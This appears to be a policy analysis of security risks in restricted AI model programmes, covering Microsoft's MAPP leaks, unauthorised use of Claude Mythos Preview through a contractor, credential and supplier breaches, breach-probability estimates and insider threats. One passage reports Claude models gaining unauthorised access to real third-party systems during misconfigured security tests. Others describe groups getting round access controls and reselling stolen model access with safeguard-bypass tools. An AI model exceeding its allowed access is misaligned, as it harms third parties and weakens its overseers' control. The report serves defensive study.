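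Microsoft has publicly confirmed a breach by one named member. In March 2012, days after Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, code appeared online that could disable computers without the fix. Yunsun Wee, a Microsoft director, wrote in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match details the company had given to members. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security response centre, which made an independent discovery very unlikely. In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had expelled it. According to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or what exactly DPTech had done. There is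 no public proof that DPTech acted on purpose or that a state was involved.

The later cases are unconfirmed. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign that it blamed on Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group.

Something similar happened four years later with SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. A researcher demonstrated a flaw in it at a hacking competition in Berlin in mid-May 2025. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft planned to release a fix on 8 July, but saw the first attacks on 7 July. It attributed them to two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, that deployed ransomware. According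 to Claims Journal (2025), the attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that designs and maintains nuclear weapons.

The case for a leak rests largely on timing. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Dustin Childs, of the security company Trend Micro, called misuse by a MAPP member "the likeliest scenario". Lawfare described the attacks as nearly identical to the Exchange case, where exploitation also began after members had received details and just before the patch came out. The simultaneous attacks by several groups are also suspicious. But the competition had already shown that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and a capable group could have used the following seven weeks to look for it. The groups could also have shared a source unrelated to MAPP.

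Microsoft investigated its members, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) first reported in July. In August a spokesperson said only that there were "multiple working theories", and Microsoft named no culprit. The Chinese government denied any involvement.

Microsoft nevertheless announced restrictions in August 2025, in effect since July, on what the programme shares with members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works. They now get a general written description, and only when the fix is released rather than in advance.

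This is a sensible way to handle a suspicion that may never be proved. Microsoft doesn't have to accuse anybody, and it can look up a country's reporting law far more easily than it can discover a company's intentions. Some of the harm falls on honest members and their customers in China, who also use Microsoft software. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese members was still worthwhile because it gave the US a better view of what China could do, although he also wanted leaks to have consequences.

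The 48-hour deadline matters less for MAPP than it seems. A member told of a flaw one day before the fix is released could wait until the fix was public and still report on time, but for a member told two weeks ahead, the deadline would fall well before the release. It is also unclear whether being told of a flaw by Microsoft counts as "discovering" it. A government that wants the information early could ask for it, and a company that depends on that government's goodwill may comply even if the deadline doesn't apply.

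### How far the precedent applies to AI models

Restricted AI programmes have the same basic design as MAPP. A company gives selected defenders something that attackers would also want, and relies on contracts to keep it from spreading. MAPP's history suggests that contracts and expulsions do little to deter a state. Microsoft expelled DPTech in 2012, but was investigating suspected leaks again in 2021 and 2025. The programme had only about 100 members, so keeping the list short does not guarantee that nothing will leak.

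AI developers have much more control after admitting a user than Microsoft did, because they can log requests and close accounts. Microsoft couldn't track the description of a flaw or take it back after sending it out. Logs should also make leaks easier to trace. Microsoft had many suspects because many MAPP members received the same details. If an approved user found a flaw with a restricted model and it later turned up in an attack, the developer could look for the accounts that had worked on it. A match wouldn't prove who leaked it, because attackers might have found the flaw on their own, but it would narrow the search.

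This advantage depends on whether the developer can see what the user does. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain. It also said it may know less about the user and their purpose when requests come through another company's platform. Even complete logs don't show what a member does with the model's answers. If a member does ordinary defensive work and then reports the results to a ministry, nothing in its requests will look wrong.

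The flaws that approved users learn about may be a bigger problem for an AI developer than they were for Microsoft. MAPP members learn about flaws that Microsoft has selected and is about to fix. An approved user can point a model at any software it chooses and find flaws that nobody has begun to fix, so a member required to report flaws within 48 hours would usually be reporting ones that attackers could still exploit. Withholding exploits from less trusted members, as Microsoft now does and as Anthropic does with its scanning service, makes the information harder to use in an attack. But a member under such a law would still have the list of flaws and would have to report them.

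## What happens if an approved organisation or its contractor is breached?

Even an honest, well-run approved organisation under no government pressure can lose control of its access. An intruder who takes over one of its accounts gets the model with the same safeguards lifted, and may also find the organisation's records of unrepaired flaws. In the main public case, in April 2026, a small group of hobbyists reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access, starting on the day Anthropic announced the model. The case involved no state or partner organisation.

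### One approval, many credentials

A developer approves an organisation, but individual people and programs send the requests. For example, a bank with access to a restricted model might give accounts to a dozen security engineers and put an API key into a program that scans its code every night. That program may come from a supplier and run on a cloud company's computers, and an outside consultancy may check the results. The developer vetted only the bank, but the engineers, the program and the outside companies all hold a credential or could obtain one.

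David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, said that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the first 40 or so companies, which he thought made a leak nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). His figure is a guess, and Anthropic has since capped the number of users per organisation in its more permissive tiers. Even so, 200 organisations with 25 users each would have 5,000 people whose laptops and logins need protecting.

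Developers also use contractors. Anthropic works with a small number of outside vendors to develop its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. These vendors aren't on any list of Glasswing partners, but their staff may be able to use a model before the partners can.

A stolen credential is hard to spot because the developer's servers check the credential, not the person using it. Requiring a second proof of identity at login stops a thief who has only a password. But after login, the user's browser keeps a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every request, and a thief who copies the token may be able to take over the session. API keys often have no second proof, because they let programs run when nobody is at the keyboard. The hardware keys that OpenAI requires therefore protect well against stolen passwords,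 but less well against malicious software on an approved user's computer.

The developer may not be able to detect the thief from the content of the requests either, because security teams routinely ask for exploits. It can still look for requests from an unfamiliar location or a jump in their volume, but an intruder who works slowly through an employee's own computer may cause neither.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

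Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorised access on 21 April. It relied on one anonymous source, who feared reprisal, and on documentation that Bloomberg viewed. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the evidence as screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on 7 April, the day the model was announced, and had used it regularly since.

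Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces more of Bloomberg's account. The forum was a private channel on the chat service Discord. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models, partly by using bots to search unsecured websites for details that developers left there.

According to the source, the group needed a contractor's access and the new model's online location. The contractor had worked on evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and related software for that work. The group guessed the location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said that details of this format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works on AI training with several leading developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that a different group had obtained the Mercor data. Bloomberg withheld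 the name of the company that had given the contractor access, citing security reasons.

Bloomberg's wording suggests that the anonymous source and the contractor were the same person. If so, the source knew the events first-hand but also had a motive to make them sound harmless. The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. The source also said that the group had sent Mythos no requests about cybersecurity and had kept to tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models too. Only the source has publicly vouched for these statements and for the guess about the model's location.

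Anthropic confirmed much less. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". A day later, Anthropic told CBS News that it had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. These statements fit the source's story about a contractor, but they don't confirm who the users were, when they got in, or whether they could use other models.

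It is also unclear how long the access lasted. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Bloomberg, reported that the group still had it. In June, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *China may have accessed Mythos* that the group had reportedly used the model for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut off the group's access. Two weeks is also the time between the launch and Bloomberg's story, so Anthropic may have learned of the problem from journalists rather than from its own monitoring. Anthropic does not appear to have published what its investigation found, so outsiders still don't know how many people used the model, what they asked it, or whether anyone else got in the same way.

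### Whose controls failed

The Next Web describes the incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance. In its view, the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor that held credentials.

A correct guess about a model's location shouldn't have been enough to gain access. A system can check, for each request, whether this user may use this model. If the source's account is accurate, either nothing made that check for Mythos Preview or the check let the contractor's account through. Whichever of Anthropic or the vendor set the permissions could have prevented this, but neither has publicly explained which of them did. Keeping a location secret is weak protection because anyone who learns the pattern can guess the next location, and here the pattern had reportedly leaked from another company.

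IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known, and recommends closer scrutiny of AI vendors. Stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have prevented the access, because it came through a company that worked for Anthropic. It also would not have prevented an earlier lapse, in which Fortune learned that the model existed from details in a publicly accessible database, before Anthropic had any partners to announce.

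### What a state could do with a similar opening

Lindner drew a blunt conclusion from the incident. If "some random Discord online forum" could get in, he told Quiroz-Gutierrez, then China already had.

He offered no evidence of a Chinese breach, and his argument understates how well placed the group was, since one person involved already had legitimate access to Anthropic's models. RAND grades an insider's operation as OC3, alongside those of major criminal groups. A state without such a person would have to recruit one or take over a contractor's account. States can do both, and RAND's experts thought such methods likely to work against an average company even at OC3. The incident is good evidence that a state could have obtained access in April, but it doesn't show that one did.

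The case is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic would have caught serious misuse. The hobbyists built websites, which someone evaluating a model might plausibly do. An intelligence service would want the model for its security skills and would have to ask it about software flaws. Those requests might have raised an alarm if they came from an ordinary evaluator's account, but they probably wouldn't if they came from an approved security team's. An approved security team's account would therefore be more useful to a state than the access the hobbyists had.

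In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the US government had restricted Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed it. This claim also came from one anonymous person. Albergotti could not establish which group had used the model, how it had gained access, or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its conversations about the export controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly attributed the restrictions to a jailbreak of Fable 5 and, as O'Brien noted, did not mention China.

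heise online's *Anthropic* connects the suspicion to SK Telecom, a South Korean operator that has run a joint venture with the state-owned China Unicom for more than twenty years. If that is what worried officials, the concern may have been about a company's business ties and not about a break-in at all. A joint venture is a reason to ask who can use an account, but it doesn't show that anyone in China did.

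### Thefts of AI access and of supplier tokens

Criminals were stealing access to AI models well before Mythos. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used paying customers' stolen API keys to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft, the group resold the access with tools for bypassing the safeguards, and buyers produced sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The customers' keys let the group use the models without breaking into Microsoft or OpenAI.

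Those users made requests that the service prohibited, which Microsoft could look for. A thief with an approved security account would have less need to break the rules, since the developer has already relaxed them for that account. Reselling the account to many buyers would still create a lot of unusual traffic, but a state that kept the account to itself would avoid that.

The theft of tokens from the chatbot Drift in August 2025, one of RUSI's examples of credential compromise, shows how far a breach at one supplier can spread. Customers had given Drift OAuth tokens, which let one program act inside another without the user's password. At various times between March and June, intruders had access to the GitHub account where Drift's owner, the software company Salesloft, stored code. They later took the customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems and used them between 8 and 18 August to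 copy Salesforce data. Google's threat intelligence team estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

The intruders' requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that each customer had authorised. The intruders did not need any customer's employee to make a mistake that month, and a second authentication step would not have stopped them, because they used tokens instead of logging in. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August by revoking the tokens, which cut off every Drift customer at once.

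The thieves then searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud keys. People sometimes paste these into support requests, and the internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data stolen from it. Cloudflare replaced them and reported no sign of misuse. A key to a restricted AI model could leak in the same way, through a sales tool unrelated to AI that the developer would have no reason to ask about during vetting.

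The victims of the Drift theft included Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies in the world, which became a launch partner of Project Glasswing eight months later. Nothing suggests that the theft gave anyone access to Mythos. But even if a developer gives access only to very capable defenders, some of them will still have suppliers that get breached.

### Access that outlives the work

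A credential can also outlast the reason for issuing it. When a contract ends, someone has to close the accounts and cancel the keys, and that person may work for a different company. If a vendor's employee leaves in March and the vendor doesn't tell the developer until June, the developer will keep accepting the former employee's credential for three months. API keys are especially easy to forget because they often belong to a program rather than a named person whose departure would prompt a check.

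A small oversight can let an intruder in, as happened to Cloudflare in 2023. That October, intruders broke into the support system of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare failed to replace one token and three service accounts (accounts used by programs) because it mistakenly believed they were unused. In November, an intruder used them to enter the systems where Cloudflare kept internal documents and code. Cloudflare thought the intruder was probably working for a state.

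Criminals also exploit neglected accounts. In 2021 a ransomware group entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, through a remote-access account that was no longer in use but still worked and did not require multi-factor authentication. The company shut the pipeline down for several days. Operators of critical infrastructure have a strong case for access to a restricted security model, but some have old accounts that nobody has reviewed in years.

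The April incident may also have involved leftover access. The Next Web describes the contractor as currently employed, but the Bloomberg text on Slashdot says the person had done contract work for the company that provided the permission, which leaves open whether that work had ended. If it had, someone should already have withdrawn the permission. If the work was still going on, the contractor needed some access, but it should not have extended to Mythos Preview.

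An expiry date is a simple remedy, because access ends unless somebody renews it. Anthropic requires members of its lowest tier to replace their API keys at least weekly, which limits how long a forgotten or stolen key stays useful. This does less against an intruder who is still inside the member's systems when the new key arrives.

### How the risk grows with the number of organisations

Suppose that each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of a breach that lets an outsider use the restricted model, and that these breaches are independent. The chance of at least one such breach in a year among *n* organisations is then 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

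Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, for which the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one breach. By June, IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* put the number at roughly 200, which raises the chance to 87%. A large programme can therefore be likely to suffer a breach even if each member's risk is low.

A year may be too long a period, since Anthropic expected competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Over six months, the figures fall to 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200. An adversary also gains much less by getting in during the last week of a head start than during the first.

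The least realistic assumption is that breaches are independent of one another. Approved organisations use many of the same cloud companies, login services and software suppliers, so one breach can expose many of them at once, as happened with Drift. The table compares the independent case with one in which each organisation's risk stays at about 1%, but half of it comes from its own mistakes and half from a single supplier that all of them use. It also shows some other values.

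| Assumption | At least one breach in a year, 50 organisations | At least one breach in a year, 200 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% each, independent | 5% | 18% |
| 1% each, independent | 39% | 87% |
| 5% each, independent | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| About 1% each, half of it from one shared supplier | 23% | 63% |
| 1% each, all of it from one shared supplier | 1% | 1% |

Shared suppliers lower the chance of *at least one* breach because they make breaches happen together. The average number of breached organisations hardly changes, and with 200 members it is about two a year in every row that assumes 1%. In the last row, 99 years out of 100 pass without any breach, and in the remaining year all 200 organisations are exposed at once. That year would be much harder to handle, because the developer would have to decide whether to cut off every defender to stop one intruder.

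The comparison keeps each organisation's total risk fixed. In practice, a shared supplier may raise that risk, because an adversary has more reason to attack a company that leads to 200 targets than one that leads to a single target. A shared supplier can also lower the risk if its security is better than its customers' would be on their own, as is often the case with large cloud companies.

A mistake at a shared contractor can cause several failures even if nobody breaches it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests, all built by the same evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Treating the tests as independent risks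 would have underestimated the chance of several failures.

Anthropic had the records but also needed time to find all four incidents. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. In August, the company came across that set, which contained an incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. These were the company's own tests and no one was trying to hide, so an intruder posing as a customer would probably be harder to find.

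The 1% figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Nobody publishes how often outsiders take over approved accounts, and general statistics on data breaches don't measure this, because most breaches would never reach the few people who use the restricted model. The rate can't be worked out from the public record either. Between April and early October 2026, Glasswing's members accumulated roughly 75 organisation-years of access (50 organisations for about two months, then 200 for about four). If the true rate were 1%, there would be a 47% chance of no breach in that time. Even at 4%, the chance would be about 5%. An absence of breaches would therefore make very high rates unlikely but would not be enough to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and no outsider can be sure that there were no breaches.

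Organisations also differ in how likely they are to be breached. Suppose that 20 of the 200 are careless and have a 5% yearly risk, while the other 180 have a 0.5% risk. The average is still close to 1%, and the chance of at least one breach in a year is 85%, almost the same as before. Bringing the careless 20 up to the standard of the rest would lower that chance to 63%, while removing 20 of the careful organisations would only lower it to 84%. A developer should therefore put more effort into finding the weakest organisations than into keeping the list short, especially as a determined adversary will be looking for them too.

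The count of approved organisations leaves out the developer's own vendors. An estimate based on the 50 initial Glasswing members would not have included the contractor in the April incident. A realistic estimate has to include everyone whose credentials give access to the model, and a developer may not have a complete list of these people.

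## What could an insider hand over?

An insider, meaning a person who misuses legitimate access, doesn't have to steal a login or fool a vetting team, because the developer or an approved organisation has already given them a login, access to the office and colleagues who answer questions. What they can pass to an adversary depends mostly on where they work. An engineer at the developer may know how the company trains its models, while an analyst at a bank may know only which of the bank's systems have unrepaired flaws.

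### Recruited, coerced, planted or self-motivated

A *recruited* insider starts as an honest employee but is later won over by an adversary with money, flattery or an appeal to loyalty. A *coerced* insider acts under threat, such as a threat to relatives in a country whose security service wants the information. A *planted* insider takes the job intending to misuse it. A *self-motivated* insider acts unprompted, perhaps to start a company, impress a new employer or take revenge, and may look for a buyer only afterwards.

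A background check at hiring is most likely to catch a planted insider, because the false name or invented career already exists when the employer looks. It can't reveal a bribe or threat that comes later. Self-motivated insiders may have no contact with a foreign service to discover, but they also lack a service's training and tend to make mistakes.

Vetting an organisation reveals almost nothing about one analyst's debts, grievances or family. If a programme has 5,000 users and, to pick a purely illustrative figure, one in a thousand would take a bribe, that is five people. The adversary would have to find them, though, and anyone it approached by mistake might tell their security team.

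Remote hiring makes it easier to plant an insider. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 became suspicious only when the laptop it had sent the new employee began loading malicious software. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 companies.

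Most of these workers seem to have wanted to earn wages for their government, and a new remote hire wouldn't normally get access to a restricted security model. But a developer that approves a company for access relies on that company's hiring checks, and hundreds of companies failed to establish who was working for them.

### What each position offers

Weights appear below for completeness, since few people in any of these positions can reach them.

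| Position | What the person could pass on | What trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the developer | Use of models, including unreleased ones; training know-how; for a few people, the weights | Logs of model use and file access, but nothing from a conversation |
| Staff at an approved organisation | Use of the restricted model; flaws it has found in the organisation's or its clients' software | The developer's record of requests and the employer's record of downloads, but nothing from a photograph of a screen |
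| Outside evaluators and government testers | Use of the model, sometimes before launch; results of tests for dangerous abilities; with deeper access, technical details or weights | The developer's logs if the tests run on its systems, otherwise mainly the tester's own |

Suppose an analyst at a bank uses a restricted model to examine the payment system, and the model finds twelve serious flaws. If the analyst describes the worst one to someone over dinner, the developer's logs will contain only approved work. The bank might notice if the analyst copied the whole list to a memory stick, but not if the analyst simply remembered one entry. Letting an outsider send requests to the model leaves much more evidence, because the developer can see each one.

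Evaluators have fewer colleagues with access, but they may use a model before any approved organisation does. Hurel and colleagues note that testing before release usually involves development checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its development.

Government officials also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release. Hurel and colleagues left government testers out of their study, so their risk ratings don't apply to officials. The researchers also warn against simply denying testers access, since testers who see too little of a model can't assess it properly.

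### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer was of data-centre technology. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but they didn't include a gated model. An adversary could have used them to build better machines for training its own models, though that would be a slow way to get a substitute for a gated one.

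Around June 2022, Ding was discussing the job of chief technology officer at a young Chinese company. The salary on offer was about $14,800 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). In its original charges, the Justice Department alleged that he stayed in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023 and met investors there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

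Two of Google's safeguards failed during this time. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Ding evaded the company's data-loss prevention software, which is meant to stop confidential files from leaving. He also allegedly left his badge with a colleague, who scanned it at a Google entrance so that Ding would appear to be at work when he was in China.

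Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, according to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had presented his company to investors the month before. They searched his activity logs and found the uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is generous in crediting Google with detecting the theft, since the evidence had been in the logs for more than a year and Google looked at it only after he had left.

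In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions in August for lack of such proof but upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government. In the judge's view, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the government.

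On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the source for these additional penalties, gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

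It is unclear how much harm the theft did. In Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer says Ding never used, passed on or tried to sell the documents. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet it went unnoticed for 19 months, which reflects poorly on Google's defences. There might have been no tip if Ding hadn't pitched a company at a public conference, which someone working for an intelligence service would be very unlikely to do.

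### Other cases at AI companies

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, with trying to intercept private conversations. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, about two days after it was installed.

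*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the room had no security camera at the time. Other cameras showed Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television, according to the FBI. OpenAI says it found no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

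Prosecutors have not proven that Alfozan was working for a state. They allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly home, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports the defence's claim that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

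A company's network can record that an employee opened a document, but not that someone photographed the screen. In another case, the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges in February 2026 against Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali. Prosecutors accuse them of taking secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending some data to Iran. According to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Google*, the couple allegedly photographed hundreds of computer screens over several months.

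Some disputes involve rival companies and no foreign state. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that xAI alleged Li had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge permanently dismissed that case in June 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so.

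She also regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. Experienced engineers often move between AI companies and bring what they have learned with them. An adversary could therefore learn something from a job interview without recruiting a spy, and the candidate might not realise they had given anything away.

### Know-how that fits into a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for new techniques or design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some concern a model's structure and training, such as a better way to select training data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make the finished model run faster or reason better.

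These insights can save an adversary a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard about every eight months. At that rate, an adversary whose methods are one year behind could get the same result with nearly two-thirds less computing power if it learned everything it had missed.

A model's weights are a large set of files in known places, so a developer can concentrate its protection on them and watch for large transfers. An insight is harder to contain because it may exist in code, a slide deck, a chat message and the memories of thirty engineers, who will still remember it after they leave. Some insights are also short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They gave the example of the attention mechanism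 in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nobody could memorise a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, so stealing one still means copying files.

The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole. Stronger adversaries require more burdensome measures. Against major criminal groups, the report proposes measures such as formal classification of data and a programme for detecting insider threats, which an ordinary company could probably manage. Against the most capable states, it considers isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Researchers work faster when they can discuss problems freely, so a developer that adopted all of these measures might lose its lead to competitors even if it prevented theft.

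A criminal group that wants to break into hospitals this month would gain little from a better training method, though it might sell the method to a state. A state with its own AI developers could use the method, but would still need time and computing power to train a model. If a restricted model's lead over other models lasts less than a year, stolen know-how may come too late to help the state match that model, but could help it match the next one.

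### How often it happens and how long it takes to notice

Nobody publishes a reliable rate of serious insider theft at AI companies. Only a handful of cases are public, among many thousands of employees, which suggests that such thefts are rare or that companies seldom discover or report them. A company that dismisses an engineer for theft may prefer not to tell its customers, and an adversary has no reason to reveal that it recruited an insider.

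General surveys cover far more incidents, but mostly of a different kind. In a 2025 survey by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, more than half of the insider incidents came from carelessness. Companies took 81 days on average to contain an incident, but that average leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, which probably involved the most skilled insiders. A company that sells insider-risk software sponsored the survey.

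The time it takes to catch an insider varies widely. OpenAI found the recorder after about two days, while Google took about 19 months to find Ding's uploads. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for almost nine years before his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, with interruptions, for more than twenty years. Both agencies vetted their staff much more strictly than a software company does and had departments dedicated to catching spies.

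The delay between a theft and its discovery matters more here than it would for most trade secrets. If an insider at an approved organisation passes on flaws for 81 days before being caught, an adversary has that long to use the ones nobody has fixed. If detection takes 19 months, other models will probably have caught up with the restricted one before anyone closes the insider's account.

### Screening by nationality

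Some governments and companies try to reduce the risk by keeping citizens of rival countries away from sensitive work. The US directive of June 2026 did this for two of Anthropic's models. Supporters point out that a state has more power over its own citizens than over other people. It can threaten their relatives, withhold their passports or appeal to their patriotism. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires citizens to assist intelligence work. Nationality is also quick to check, whereas a grievance or a secret debt may never come to light.

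An example with invented figures illustrates what screening by country of origin could achieve at best. Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 come from a rival country, and that 0.5% of those 100 would pass on secrets, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. The company would then expect 0.5 insiders among the 100 and 0.45 among the other 900. Excluding the 100 would remove just over half of the risk, but it would turn away 199 honest people for every insider. The benefit would shrink if the adversary responded by recruiting from the 900.

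Adversaries also recruit American-born citizens, as the Ames and Hanssen cases show. People can also change citizenship or hold more than one. *Silicon Valley engineers charged in Google trade secrets transfer to Iran* (Poddar, 2026) reports that, of the three accused engineers, Samaneh Ghandali had become a US citizen, Khosravi had permanent residency, and Soroor Ghandali had a student visa. US export rules generally treat naturalized citizens and permanent residents like other Americans, so a company applying those rules would have stopped only Soroor Ghandali. In a case outside the AI industry, the Justice Department announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China who had transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed missile-detection technology.

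An employer could screen by birthplace or ancestry instead, but US law generally forbids such discrimination in hiring. The employer would also have to decide which countries count as rivals. A rule aimed at Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out of Google, but it would not have affected Alfozan.

Excluding foreign researchers would deprive American AI companies of a great deal of talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. Suspicion can also drive away people whom no rule excludes. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent, conducted after a series of federal prosecutions, in which 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Judge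 Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case if it had involved a country other than China.

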